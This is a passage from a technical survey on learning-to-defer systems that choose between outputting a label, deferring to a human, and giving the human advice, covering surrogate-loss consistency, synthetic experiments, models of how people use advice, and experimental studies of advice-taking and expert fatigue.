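$$(b-\delta,\;C)\quad\text{and}\quad(b,\;b+\varepsilon)$$

expert 1 is best but the loss has its minimum at expert 2. The result survives several attempts at repair, including applying an increasing function to the costs, rescaling the advice scores and changing the routing losses.

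Theorem 3 of the October version covers exponential and logistic losses. For every $c_0$ between 0 and $C$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that, with the rows

$$(c_0,\;C)\quad\text{and}\quad(c_0+\delta,\;c_0+\delta),$$

expert 1 is best, but every set of scores with a surrogate excess below some fixed positive number chooses expert 2 and loses $\delta$. This is stronger in one respect, since it also covers training that only comes close to the minimum. The proof extends to advice losses that aren't convex.

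Both proofs use the fact that minimising over the advice score reduces each expert's row to one number, which rises when either cost rises. If two rows have the same lowest cost but the unused option has a higher cost in the first row, the first row's number is strictly larger. A small enough cut in the first row's lowest cost then makes expert 1 the better choice while leaving that row's number larger.

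### The synthetic test

In the March version Montreuil and colleagues built an artificial problem to see whether trained networks fail in this way. Inputs are random points in a square, and the two halves of the square have different expected costs:

| | Expert 1 alone | Expert 1 advised | Expert 2 alone | Expert 2 advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 0.38 | 1.08 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Right half | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

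The best choice is expert 1 alone on the left and expert 1 with advice on the right, for an average cost of 0.28. On the left, the logistic product loss compresses the rows to 0.837 for expert 1 and 0.700 for expert 2, so its minimum is at expert 2, the wrong choice. On the right, it leads to the correct choice, expert 1 with advice. Ordinary deferral should be right on the left, but it can't take the best action on the right because it doesn't use advice.

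The team trained the same small network with each loss, on up to 5,000 examples and with five random seeds. These are the results at the largest size:

| Training loss | Average cost | Cost on the left | Cost on the right | Best action on the left | Best action on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss over all four pairs | 0.281 | 0.381 | 0.181 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Product loss | 0.334 | 0.484 | 0.184 | 18.0% | 99.0% |
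| Ordinary deferral, no advice | 0.342 | 0.383 | 0.300 | 97.5% | 0% |

The product loss was hardly better than having no advice. At its minimum, the cost would be at least 0.50 on the left and at least 0.34 on average. The network did slightly better than this only because training had not fully reached the minimum, so reducing the loss further would have made the decisions worse.

Montreuil and colleagues chose the costs on the left to trigger the theorem. The experiment confirms that real networks behave as the theorem predicts, but it doesn't show how often such cost tables occur in practice. The failure requires one expert to have an option much worse than that expert's best. Misleading advice would create such an option, and so would an expensive test that adds no useful information.

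### Two-step designs that work

Choosing the expert and the advice separately can still give the best decision, because the best policy also finds each expert's best advice and then compares the experts. Whether a separate choice succeeds depends on the quantity used to compare the experts.

Suppose a continuous function $G$ turns each expert's row of costs into one number, and the system picks the expert with the smallest number. Proposition B.5 of the October version shows that this gives a best expert on every possible table if and only if $G$ depends only on the row's lowest cost and strictly increases with it. The other entries can't matter because, for every $\epsilon > 0$, a row whose lowest cost is $m$ must get a smaller number than a row in which every cost is $m+\epsilon$, and a larger number than a row in which every cost is $m-\epsilon$. By continuity, its number must equal that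 of a row in which every cost is $m$.

The proposition requires choosing the expert and the advice together, by taking the top-scoring pair. Choosing the expert by adding up the probabilities of that expert's pairs can pick the wrong one, even after training with weighted cross-entropy over all pairs, which is consistent. In the table with rows (0.10, 0.90) and (0.20, 0.20), and with $C=1$, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for expert 1 and 0.8 and 0.8 for expert 2. Expert 1 has the largest single weight, but the totals are 1.0 and 1.6, so adding up would pick expert 2.

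The network can still have separate parts. In the March experiments, each pair's score was the sum of a routing term for the expert and an advice term for the pair. This caused no problems because both the loss and the final decision compared all the pairs at once.

The most direct sound method is to estimate the expected cost of every pair from the input, find the minimum for each expert and choose the expert with the lowest minimum. The main method of the October version does this. If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, the expected cost of the decision is at most $2\epsilon$ above the lowest possible. In the table above, errors of less than 0.05 can't change the choice of expert.

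Training the advice rules and the router in sequence also works. The first step trains an advice rule for each expert by solving a weighted classification problem over that expert's advice options. The second step runs each rule on records that were not used to train it and calculates the cost that expert would have incurred with the selected advice. The third step trains an ordinary deferral system, the router, on those costs. The router receives one cost per expert, and if the advice rules are good, the average of that cost is close to the lowest cost in the expert's row. The extra cost of the whole system is at most the router's own excess plus the excess of the advice rule for the expert who should have had the case, so a poor rule for another expert does not increase this bound.

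Someone who wants to train everything at once could compromise by using a smooth approximation to the minimum. The function $-\tau\log\sum_k e^{-c_k/\tau}$ is never above the lowest cost in the row and at most $\tau\log(K+1)$ below it, where $K+1$ is the number of advice options. It breaks the condition in Proposition B.5, so it will misroute some cases, but this adds at most $\tau\log(K+1)$ to the expected cost of any one case. For two options and $\tau=0.01$, that is 0.007. The bound holds when the function is applied to expected costs. Applying it to the costs of single records would favour advice that helps only in hindsight, because the average of the minima is lower than the minimum of the averages.

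## How does a model of the human's use of advice enter the weights?

Even a consistent loss finds the best action only for the costs that went into its weights. When an action defers to a person, the hard part of that cost to find out is how often the person is wrong after seeing the advice. Let $\varepsilon_k(x)$ be this error rate on cases with input $x$ when the human sees advice $k$, with $k=0$ for no advice. With one human and a fixed constant $C$, the average weight of deferring with advice $k$ is

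$$\bar w_k(x)=C-\varepsilon_k(x)-\beta-\gamma_k .$$

The organisation knows the fees $\beta$ and $\gamma_k$, and the labels' weights don't involve the human. The human-advice model is therefore needed only for $\varepsilon_k(x)$, for each deferring action. Whether the human trusts or understands the advice affects the weights only through $\varepsilon_k(x)$.

Montreuil and colleagues model each expert as a fixed function of the input and the revealed advice, which suits their tests, where the experts are prediction models. A person may answer the same case differently on different days, or may know something that isn't in the record. The formula still holds, because $\varepsilon_k(x)$ averages over both.

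The formula also doesn't depend on how the human's answers with and without advice are related on the same case. In the running example, the human is right on 72% of cases alone and 84% with advice. The advice might correct a wrong answer on 12% of cases and never turn a right answer into a wrong one, or it might correct 15% and turn 3% wrong. The average weights are the same either way. If the constant is instead the largest cost on each record, as in the March version, the second pattern raises every action's average weight by the same amount, about 0.0015, so the differences between actions don't change.

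### Three ways to supply the error rate

The most direct way is to record the human's answer under every condition and compute each record's weights from those answers. This requires no theory of behaviour, but it needs many answers. With a hundred similar records, the standard error of an 84% accuracy is about 3.7 percentage points. The loss from choosing label 1 is only 0.05 higher than the loss from deferring to the advised human, so a hundred answers would leave the choice in doubt.

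A second option is to fit a model that predicts whether the human will be right, and to use its predicted error rate in the weights instead of the recorded error. Because the loss is linear in the weights, this doesn't change the average loss if the predictions are right on average at each input. The predictor may use the true label and the content of the advice, since its output affects only the weights. For example, if the human is better at recognising label 2, records with that label can get a larger weight for deferral. The October version's main method also uses such a predictor, with the unaided human as the reference.

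The simplest way to model the human's use of advice is to assume a rule of behaviour, such as a fixed probability that the human follows the advice. The designer then needs only the accuracy of the human alone, the accuracy of the advice and how often both are right. Existing records may contain all three, even if the human has never seen the advice. But the accuracy of the weights depends on how well the assumed rule describes the human's behaviour.

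### From following advice to being right

In the running example, the advice is now a suggested label, such as a laboratory's reading of a test, and is right on 72% of cases. It must draw on information outside $x$, since no rule based on $x$ alone is right on more than 70%. With two labels, the human and the advice either agree or exactly one of them is right. We assume that the human keeps their own answer when the advice agrees with it. When the advice disagrees, the human adopts correct advice 75% of the time and rejects wrong advice 85% of the time.

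| Before the human sees the advice | Share of cases | Human right after seeing it | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 52% | 100% | 52% |
| Only the advice right | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Only the human right | 20% | 85% | 17% |
| Neither right | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 84% |

The expected error is 0.16, and the two fees bring the cost to 0.25.

Writing $u$ for the rate of adopting correct advice and $r$ for the rate of resisting wrong advice, the accuracy here is $0.52+0.20u+0.20r$. Other habits give other weights, with $C=1.1$ as before:

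| Human | $u$ | $r$ | Accuracy with advice | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating, as above | 75% | 85% | 84% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Always follows advice | 100% | 0% | 72% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Over-relies on advice | 95% | 20% | 75% | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Ignores advice | 0% | 100% | 72% | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Label 1 has a cost of 0.30 and a weight of 0.80. Only the discriminating human does better than that.

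Suppose the real human is the discriminating one, but the designer assumes that people always follow advice. This assumption lowers the weight of the advised human from 0.85 to 0.73, so label 1 has the largest weight and training correctly selects it. The system then outputs label 1 with a loss of 0.30, when deferring with advice would have given 0.25. If the designer instead assumes a discriminating human and the real one over-relies on advice, the system defers with advice for a loss of 0.34, although label 1 is the best choice for this human. Even deferring without advice would be better, with a loss of 0.33, because the advice raises this human's accuracy by three percentage points but providing it adds 0.04 to the loss.

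Over-reliance lowers accuracy so much because the advice is no more accurate than the human. Compared with the discriminating human, the over-relying human gains four percentage points of accuracy by adopting correct advice more often, but loses thirteen by accepting far more wrong advice. For the advised human to beat label 1 in this example, $u+r$ must exceed 1.35, but the sum is exactly 1 for a human who always follows advice or always ignores it.

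### What a wrong model can cost

Errors in the human-advice model have a limited effect. At some input, let $\bar c_i$ be the true conditional expected cost of action $i$ and $\hat c_i$ the estimate, and suppose that every estimate is within $e$ of the truth. The system picks the action $a$ with the lowest estimate, while the best action is really $b$. Then

$$\bar c_a\;\le\;\hat c_a+e\;\le\;\hat c_b+e\;\le\;\bar c_b+2e .$$

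The first and last steps hold because each estimate is within $e$ of the true cost, and the middle step holds because $a$ has the lowest estimate. The cost of the chosen action is therefore at most $2e$ above the lowest cost. In general, this bound can't be reduced to a smaller multiple of $e$. For example, if two actions have costs of 0.20 and 0.40 and both estimates are 0.30, then $e=0.10$, and choosing the second action in the tie adds 0.20, which is $2e$.

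The loss can reach $2e$ only if the costs of two actions are wrong in opposite directions. If only one action's cost is wrong, the loss is at most $e$. The designer who assumed that people always follow advice misjudged one action's cost by 0.12 but lost only 0.05, because label 1 was a good second choice.

The argument also gives the accuracy the model needs. If every estimate is within $e$ of its true value and the best action leads by more than $2e$, the choice is right. In the example the lead is 0.05, so errors below 0.025 don't change the decision. If only the advised human's accuracy is in doubt, any estimate above 79% gives the right decision. An error of ten percentage points in $u$ or $r$ shifts the cost by 0.02, because each rate applies to a fifth of cases. When the human and the advice rarely disagree, a crude model of how the human resolves disagreements is good enough.

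The bound applies at each input separately, so knowing the advised human's overall accuracy isn't enough. Suppose the advised human is right on 99% of cases in one half of the inputs and 69% in the other, while label 1 is right on 70% in both. A designer who used the overall accuracy of 84% everywhere would defer every case, for an average loss of 0.25. A designer who knew the two rates would defer the first half, with an average loss of 0.10, and output label 1 on the second, with an average loss of 0.30, which gives 0.20 overall.

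Training adds its own error. If the trained policy's cost is within $t$ of the lowest under the estimated costs, its true cost is within $2e+t$ of the lowest. More records and longer training can reduce $t$, but they do not reduce $e$ if the designer has assumed the wrong rule of behaviour.

### One probability of following advice

The simplest behavioural rule is a single number $p$, the probability that the human accepts advice that contradicts their own judgement. If $p$ is the same whether the advice is right or wrong, then $u=p$ and $r=1-p$. With two labels, the accuracy becomes

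$$(1-p)\times\text{accuracy of the human}+p\times\text{accuracy of the advice}.$$

The formula's value is never above the higher of the two accuracies. In the example both are 72%, so the formula gives 72% for any $p$, and a system that used it would have no reason to request advice.

Measuring $p$ more carefully doesn't help. The discriminating human accepts correct contrary advice in 15% of all cases and wrong contrary advice in 3%. Disagreements make up 40% of cases, so the acceptance rate is $18/40=45$%. A designer who measured this rate exactly and applied it to every disagreement would still predict an accuracy of 72%, and would still lose 0.05 by choosing label 1. The human's accuracy rises to 84% because they accept correct advice much more often than wrong advice, and an average acceptance rate doesn't capture that difference.

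One remedy is to let acceptance depend on something related to correctness. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) uses the human's confidence in their own first judgement, because earlier studies had found that confident people are less likely to accept contrary advice. Suppose the human in the example accepts contrary advice exactly when unsure, and is unsure in 75% of the disagreements where they are wrong and 15% of those where they are right. A model that includes this pattern recovers the 84%. If the human reports confidence only after the system has chosen, the report can be used to compute the training weights but not as an input to the policy.

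### Advice that allows for refusal

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, built a probability of following advice into problems with many steps, such as driving or playing a game. The human makes every move. At each state $s$ the system recommends an action or stays silent, and silence corresponds to deferring without advice. The human has a usual way of acting, which picks action $a$ with probability $\pi^H(a\mid s)$. If the system recommends action $a'$, the human takes it with probability $\theta(s,a')$, called the adherence level. Otherwise they choose among the remaining actions in their usual proportions:

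$$\Pr(a\mid s,a')=\big(1-\theta(s,a')\big)\,\frac{\pi^H(a\mid s)}{1-\pi^H(a'\mid s)}\qquad\text{for }a\neq a'.$$

The value of a recommendation is the average value of the actions the human might take, weighted by the probability that the human takes each one. In a one-step problem, this average serves as the conditional expected cost.

Adherence can depend on what the system recommends, so the best recommendation isn't always the best action. Suppose three routes are worth 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, and a driver always takes the third without advice. The driver would follow a recommendation to take the first route 30% of the time, because it is unfamiliar, and a recommendation to take the second 90% of the time. Recommending the first route is worth $0.3\times1.0+0.7\times0.2=0.44$, and recommending the second is worth $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$, so the system should recommend the second. Chen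 and colleagues credit Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) with showing that low adherence can make the best advice differ from the best decision.

$\theta$ is the share of all cases in which the human takes the recommended action, including those in which they would have taken it anyway, so it differs from the acceptance rate $p$. In the running example, the discriminating human ends up with the suggested label in 78% of cases ($\theta$) but accepts contrary advice only 45% of the time ($p$). Using one in place of the other in a formula would give the wrong weights.

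The adherence model also leaves out the human's private knowledge. The human's choice depends only on the state and the recommendation, and the reward depends only on the state and the action, so an advised human can't do better on average than the best single action at that state. The human in the running example does better, with 84% against 70% for label 1, because they know something that $x$ doesn't contain. The adherence model therefore suits a driver who has to keep driving. It would be poor for deciding whether a doctor or a classifier should take a case, because it leaves out the doctor's extra knowledge.

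Chen and colleagues do not need to know the adherence level beforehand. Their first algorithm starts by assuming full adherence, chooses the best advice on that assumption, and lowers its estimates as the human refuses advice. It relies on their result that higher adherence can't lower the value of the best advice policy. That result holds as long as recommending an action never makes the human less likely to take it. If the human tended to do the opposite of what was recommended, the system could get better results by recommending the wrong action. Starting with a high estimate leads the system to give advice, and the human's responses then show whether the estimate is right. If the estimate started too low, the system might never give the advice needed to correct it.

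They also subtract a penalty from the reward each time the system gives advice, which works like the advice fee. They prove that the best policy under this penalty gives advice only when that advice, followed by the best later advice, improves on leaving the human alone for the rest of the episode by at least the penalty. With one step left, this is the earlier test for buying advice, except that it allows a tie. Another of their algorithms learns good policies for all penalty sizes together, so a user who wants less advice can raise the penalty without retraining the system.

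### Charging for disagreement

Refusal is not the only cost of contrary advice. Wolczynski and colleagues also count the time and effort an expert spends on a recommendation that contradicts their first judgement. In their setting the human makes every final decision, and the system chooses when to recommend a label and which one. Let $h$ be the human's first judgement, $\hat y$ the recommended label, or $h$ itself if the system stays silent, and $\alpha$ the cost of reconciling one disagreement, in units of one error. The expected cost on one record is

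$$p\,\mathbf 1\{\hat y\neq y\}+(1-p)\,\mathbf 1\{h\neq y\}+\alpha\,\mathbf 1\{\hat y\neq h\}.$$

The middle term is the error that remains if the human refuses. It doesn't depend on the recommendation, so Wolczynski and colleagues drop it, just as the reduction drops its offset. The remaining terms are an ordinary error multiplied by $p$ and the penalty for disagreement. Records on which the human would probably refuse therefore have little influence on which labels the system learns to recommend.

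With two labels, one side of every disagreement is right. If contrary advice is right with probability $q$, and acceptance doesn't depend on whether it is right, giving it reduces the expected error by $p(2q-1)$. The system should give it when

$$p\,(2q-1)>\alpha .$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, advice that is right 90% of the time is worth giving even if the human accepts it only 40% of the time, because it reduces the expected error by 0.32. Advice that is right 55% of the time isn't worth giving at an acceptance rate of 60%, because the reduction is only 0.06. Wolczynski and colleagues train on the full objective, but in use their system withholds any advice whose predicted probability of acceptance is below one half. The objective doesn't require that cut-off, which would block the better of these two pieces of advice.

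Charging $\alpha$ for each disagreement between the human and the advice changes the opening formula of this section, because the human's behaviour now affects the fees as well as the error rate. In the running example they disagree on 40% of cases, so the expected cost of the advised human rises from 0.25 to $0.25+0.4\alpha$. Label 1 becomes a better choice than deferring once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.125, an eighth of the cost of an error, even though the human's accuracy is still 84%.

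Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method, TeamRules, on simulated humans. On an artificial checkerboard dataset with no penalty for disagreement, a simulated human who was usually but not always sensible about accepting advice erred on 9.3% of cases when working alone. The error rate was 8.4% with TeamRules and 17.7% with rules trained for accuracy alone and shown on every case. The setup favoured TeamRules, because it was given exactly which advice the simulated human would accept, and the researchers had limited the rules so that none could be more than 50% accurate without information about the human. When the simulated human accepted advice exactly where it helped and disagreement carried no penalty, the rules trained for accuracy alone often did best.

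*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) lets acceptance depend on both the human's own confidence and the confidence displayed with the advice. In the reduction, the same suggestion shown with 60% confidence and with 95% confidence is two different actions, each with its own error rate. A higher displayed figure makes acceptance more likely, which creates an incentive to exaggerate it. Wolczynski and colleagues avoid this by displaying the precision of the rule behind the advice, which is the share of the rule's recommendations that were right before deployment.

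### When the human advises the model

The roles can also be reversed, so that the human answers first and a model uses that answer to make the final decision. Montreuil and colleagues describe *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) as doing this by giving human feedback to a single predictor. The system either outputs a label from $x$ alone or obtains the human's answer $M$ for a fee and passes both $x$ and $M$ to the predictor. In terms of the protocol with advice, the predictor is the expert, the human's answer is the advice, and the human's fee is the advice fee.

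This changes the error rate in the weight. If the human decides, the error rate is $\Pr(M\neq Y\mid X=x)$. If the best possible predictor decides after seeing $M$, it is

$$1-\mathbb E\Big[\max_y\Pr(Y=y\mid X=x,M)\;\Big|\;X=x\Big].$$

A good enough predictor that sees the human's answer has an error rate no higher than the human's, because it can copy the answer, and no higher than that of the best label, because it can ignore the answer. With such a predictor, the weight of asking can rise but not fall.

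Letting a predictor use the human's unaided answer doesn't always raise the weight of asking for it. In the running example, the unaided human gives one of two labels and is right on 72% of cases. At this input, a predictor can copy the answer, reverse it, or output a fixed label. Copying is best, so the weight of asking stays at 0.77. Suppose the human also says whether they are sure. They are sure on 60% of cases and right on 90% of those, and right on 45% of the rest, which again makes 72% overall. Label 1 is the true label on 70% of cases in each group. The predictor should copy the sure answers and output label 1 for the unsure ones, which makes it right on $54+28=82$% of cases. The cost of asking is now $0.18+0.05=0.23$, and its weight is 0.87. That is more than the 0.85 for the advised human, so the best action is to ask for an unaided answer and let the predictor decide.

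The designer no longer needs to know how the human reacts to advice, because the human sees none. But knowing the human's accuracy is no longer enough, because the predictor depends on which mistakes the human makes and when. For example, a human who is wrong 70% of the time on a two-label problem is a poor decision-maker but a useful source of information, because reversing their answers gives the right label 70% of the time.

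The weights also depend on how good the predictor is. One should train it first and measure its errors on records it didn't learn from, since its errors on training records would be too low and would make asking look too attractive. An unfinished predictor's errors would be too high and would make asking look less attractive than it should. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies this second problem for numerical forecasts that arrive one after another. The system makes its own forecast $h$, and if it buys an expert's forecast $M$, it outputs $M+\Delta(M-h)$, where $\Delta$ is a correction function that it fixed before seeing $M$. The loss from asking is the squared error that remains after the best available correction, plus the fee.

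Suppose the system's own temperature forecast has an average squared error of 4. The expert's forecast runs 3 degrees too high, with random errors whose variance is 1, and consulting the expert adds 0.5 to the loss. Used unchanged, the expert's forecast gives a loss of $9+1+0.5=10.5$, so it isn't worth asking for. With the bias removed, the loss is 1.5, which is below 4. But for a system that has removed only one of the three degrees, the loss is $4+1+0.5=5.5$. If the system decides by that figure, it stops asking and gets no more answers from which to learn the rest of the correction.

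As a remedy, Montreuil and colleagues propose treating the observed loss as the sum of the best attainable loss and a learning error that will shrink. They prove that the total learning error grows at most logarithmically with the number of purchases, and the system keeps asking an expert whose corrected forecasts could still be worth the fee. The proof assumes that a fixed model of bounded size can describe the best corrections, and that asking doesn't change the expert's answer or the outcome. In four tests, a version with cubic corrections had lower total costs than seven methods that use experts' answers unchanged.

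## Can the human's response to advice be predicted, and does it stay the same?

The weight for deferring with advice depends on how often the human is wrong after seeing the advice. The running example assumes that this error rate is 16% and that it stays the same whatever the system does with its other cases. Experiments with human participants suggest that the rate is hard to derive from a theory of behaviour but fairly easy to measure. Keeping the measurement valid is harder, because people respond differently when advice becomes more frequent, when the stakes rise and when they get tired.

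### What people do with a suggestion

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers 32 questions with two possible answers each, all on one of four topics: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or whether a person in census data earned at least $50,000. Participants marked an answer on a slider, saw advice, and could then move the slider. All the advice came from the averaged answers of earlier participants, but one group was told it came from an AI and the other was told it came from people.

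Participants often kept their original answer after seeing the advice. In the first experiments, with 436 people, those who thought the advice came from an AI changed their answer on 34% of the sarcasm questions and 54.5% of the city questions, with the other two topics in between. The AI label raised this share by about six percentage points on three topics and lowered it by about six on sarcasm, the only topic where participants expected people to do better than an AI. Among those who changed their answer, the label did not significantly affect how much they changed it. Vodrahalli and colleagues therefore split the response into two stages, whether a person uses the advice and how much they then adjust their answer.

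In the first stage of the fitted model, being one standard deviation more confident in the first answer cut the odds of moving by 44%. This supports Wolczynski and colleagues' rule that people accept contrary advice when they are unsure. But moving the slider doesn't always change the label. Someone who goes from 60% to 80% sure of the same answer has used the advice without changing the final decision, so the rates of moving can't stand in for the acceptance rates in the weights.

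The team also tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from a photograph whether to biopsy a patch of skin. Advice from an image classifier raised their accuracy from 67.6% to 74.0%. They under-relied on the advice, which was right 83.3% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. The more experienced dermatologists were less likely to respond to the advice.

People also sometimes rely on advice too much. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, examined data from an earlier experiment in which people estimated the risk that a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, first alone and then after seeing an algorithm's estimate. The person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of those the person's revised estimate was less accurate.

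Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, tested whether a family of theories could predict which AI suggestions people accept. Each theory combined an account of how people value accepting or rejecting a prediction with an account of how they turn those values into a choice. The study had 404 crowdworkers each judge 40 loan applications with the help of an AI model. The model gave a prediction and a calibrated confidence, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time.

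Theories of how people respond to advice did worse than a plain logistic regression on the loan's features and the AI's output when they left out the person's own opinion of the loan. When Wang and colleagues added an estimate of that opinion, learned from 211 other people who had judged loans without help, the best theories only matched the regression. Someone who only needs the weights can therefore use an ordinary predictor. The predictor should be trained on whether the final answer is right, because knowing whether the person accepted the advice isn't enough to determine that.

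The theories did help to show what happens when the stakes change. Every worker gained 10 points for a right answer, but some lost 5 points for a wrong one and others lost 20. In the best-fitting theory, a person first combines their own confidence in the AI's prediction with the AI's confidence, and then distorts the result. A combined confidence of 80% counts as about 94% when the penalty is small and about 71% when it is large. Workers facing the large penalty also relied more on their own judgement. So if a hospital decides that a missed tumour should count five times as much as before, and tells its doctors, recomputing the costs from their old answers isn't enough, because their use of advice may have changed too.

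### Measuring accuracy directly

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measure how often people are right at each level of advice and work out the best system from the resulting curve, without relying on a theory of behaviour.

In a fact-checking task in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements as true or false, and could search the web. They also saw a calibrated probability that the statement was true, which came from GPT-4o, then a leading language model. Let $\theta$ be that probability and $V(\theta)$ the share of people's answers that were right when they saw it. If the system outputs the more likely label, it is right with probability $\max\{\theta,1-\theta\}$, so ignoring fees, it should defer whenever $V(\theta)$ is larger. The human error rate used in the weight is $1-V(\theta)$.

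At $\theta=0.5$ people were right 62% of the time, against 50% for the model. But when $\theta$ was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better to copy the model. Overall they scored 73.5%, almost the same as the model's 73.3%, which hides how different the two were on particular statements. From this one curve Agarwal and colleagues predicted the accuracy of several systems:

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy |
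|---|---|---|
| People, on every statement | The overall share of true statements | 67.3% |
| People, on every statement | One of three levels of probability | 73.2% |
| People, on every statement | The exact probability | 73.5% |
| The model where it is confident, people elsewhere | The share of true statements among those they get | 74.8% |
| The model where it is confident, people elsewhere | The exact probability | 75.1% |

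In September 2024 they ran all five systems with new participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. This is good evidence for measuring instead of modelling, since three of the five systems showed people something other than the exact probability used in the first experiment.

In the table, showing people the model's probability improves results by about six points if they decide every case, but by only 0.3 if the system keeps the cases where the model is confident. On the uncertain cases that remain, the advised and unadvised human have nearly the same weight, because a probability near one half gives a person little information.

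Better models reduce the human's role further. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, and kept the human curve from 2024. The best system still sends people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but it is only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. That comparison ignores the cost of people's time, so even a small fee would favour full automation on this task. The participants were laypeople who spent about 47 seconds on a statement, and the result may not carry over to specialists with information the model lacks.

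A curve for the average person can also be wrong for a particular person. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, by Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, introduces Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a user. It chooses a form of support for each case, checks whether the user's answer was right, and updates its estimate of that user's error rate under each form. They tested it on 80 people.

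In an image task with 30 participants, the options were no help, a model's prediction or the answers of other annotators. One version of Modiste had a significantly lower error rate than every fixed rule, but the researchers had blurred different animals for different sources of help so that no single option could be good for all the images. The other 50 people answered exam questions in four subjects, with or without answers from an older language model. Modiste did better than no help but, on average, no better than always showing the model's answers, although it did learn to withhold them from some people who were good at mathematics. Each condition had only five or ten people, and only each person's last ten answers counted, so these comparisons could easily miss a small gain. Personal weights seem worthwhile where people differ in which advice helps them, but most participants in the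 exam task did better with the model.

### The policy changes the response

Noti and Chen ran an experiment to test whether giving advice less often could help. They recruited 1,096 crowdworkers, who each estimated the risk for 50 defendants, first without advice. In four of the five conditions, the system could then show the algorithm's estimate, and the person could revise their own. The learned policy was a classifier trained on 6,250 earlier human estimates to recognise when the algorithm would be closer to the truth. The quadratic score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. For the error rates, an estimate above 30% counts as a prediction that the defendant will break the terms.

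| When the advice appeared | Quadratic score | Advice copied exactly | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 30.5% | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| At random | 0.755 | 68.3% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 73.5% | 22.9% | 51.4% |
| Exactly when the algorithm was closer | 0.825 | 72.3% | 19.6% | 37.5% |

The learned policy gave advice on 37% of cases and beat constant advice. However, its participants also missed the most defendants who went on to break the terms of their release, and the way the policy was trained may be part of the reason. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30%, and the person estimates 10% while the algorithm estimates 30%. In 70% of such cases the defendant keeps to the terms, so the person's estimate turns out closer and the training record is marked "don't advise". Yet the algorithm's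 estimate has the lower expected squared error, at 0.21 against 0.25. Labelling records by hindsight in this way breaks the reduction, and here it leaves low estimates uncorrected. Weighting each record by the difference in squared error would remove the bias.

The column of copied advice shows that people copied advice more than twice as often when it was occasional as when it was constant. The conditions differ in other ways, but among participants who got advice at random, those who happened to see less of it also followed it more (a correlation of −0.23). Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect.

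If people take advice more seriously when it is rare, this scarcity effect can reverse a decision. In the running example, suppose the human's rates of accepting correct and wrong contrary advice both shrink by a factor $f$ when advice becomes common. The human's accuracy is then $0.72+0.12f$, and the cost of deferring with advice is $0.37-0.12f$, which equals the original 0.25 at $f=1$. If acceptance falls as much as it did between the learned policy and constant advice, $f$ is about 0.41 and the cost is 0.32, which is worse than the 0.30 for outputting label 1. But if the system switches to outputting label 1, advice becomes rare, acceptance rises, and deferring with advice is again the better choice. A policy trained on records from either condition therefore changes how often advice is given, which makes its own weights inaccurate. One solution is to fix a few frequencies of advice, measure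 people's accuracy at each, and choose the frequency with the lowest total cost.

Constant advice can also change the answers people give before they see the advice on a case. Participants who got no advice estimated zero risk 10.5% of the time, and those estimates were more accurate than their estimates were on average. The algorithm never estimated zero. People who always saw its estimates almost stopped estimating zero, even in their first answers, while those with the learned policy kept doing so. Advice on earlier cases can therefore lower the weight of the unaided human.

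The choice of cases to defer can also change how people respond, so an accuracy measured on a random sample may not hold for the cases a trained policy sends. In the fact-checking study, people who see no probability still know roughly what share of the statements they get are true. That share is 65% if they get every statement but 57% if the system keeps the confident cases, and their predicted accuracy falls from 67% to 64%. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model gave it a 100% probability of being true than when it gave 50%.

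### Experts who change during the day

Human accuracy also changes for reasons unrelated to advice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

If the expert's accuracy depends only on the time of day, the reduction needs little change. The time is known before the system chooses, so it should be part of the input. A system that ignores it relies on the expert's average accuracy over the day, and may keep deferring to a tired expert when outputting a label itself would give a lower loss.

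Mou and colleagues built two systems that account for time. The first has a separate deferral score for each position in a working session, and the second uses a recurrent network that also receives the expert's latest known result. The recurrent network was tested on small photographs in ten classes, with simulated experts who followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators. It raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. When the team replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, though the third was too small to distinguish from chance with only 200 answers. A chest X-ray test also showed a clear gain, but it used a simulated expert whose drift the team had deliberately exaggerated.

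Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern of the day. Withholding the expert's results reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points. Those results became more useful when the expert departed from the pattern, but the system gets results only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check.

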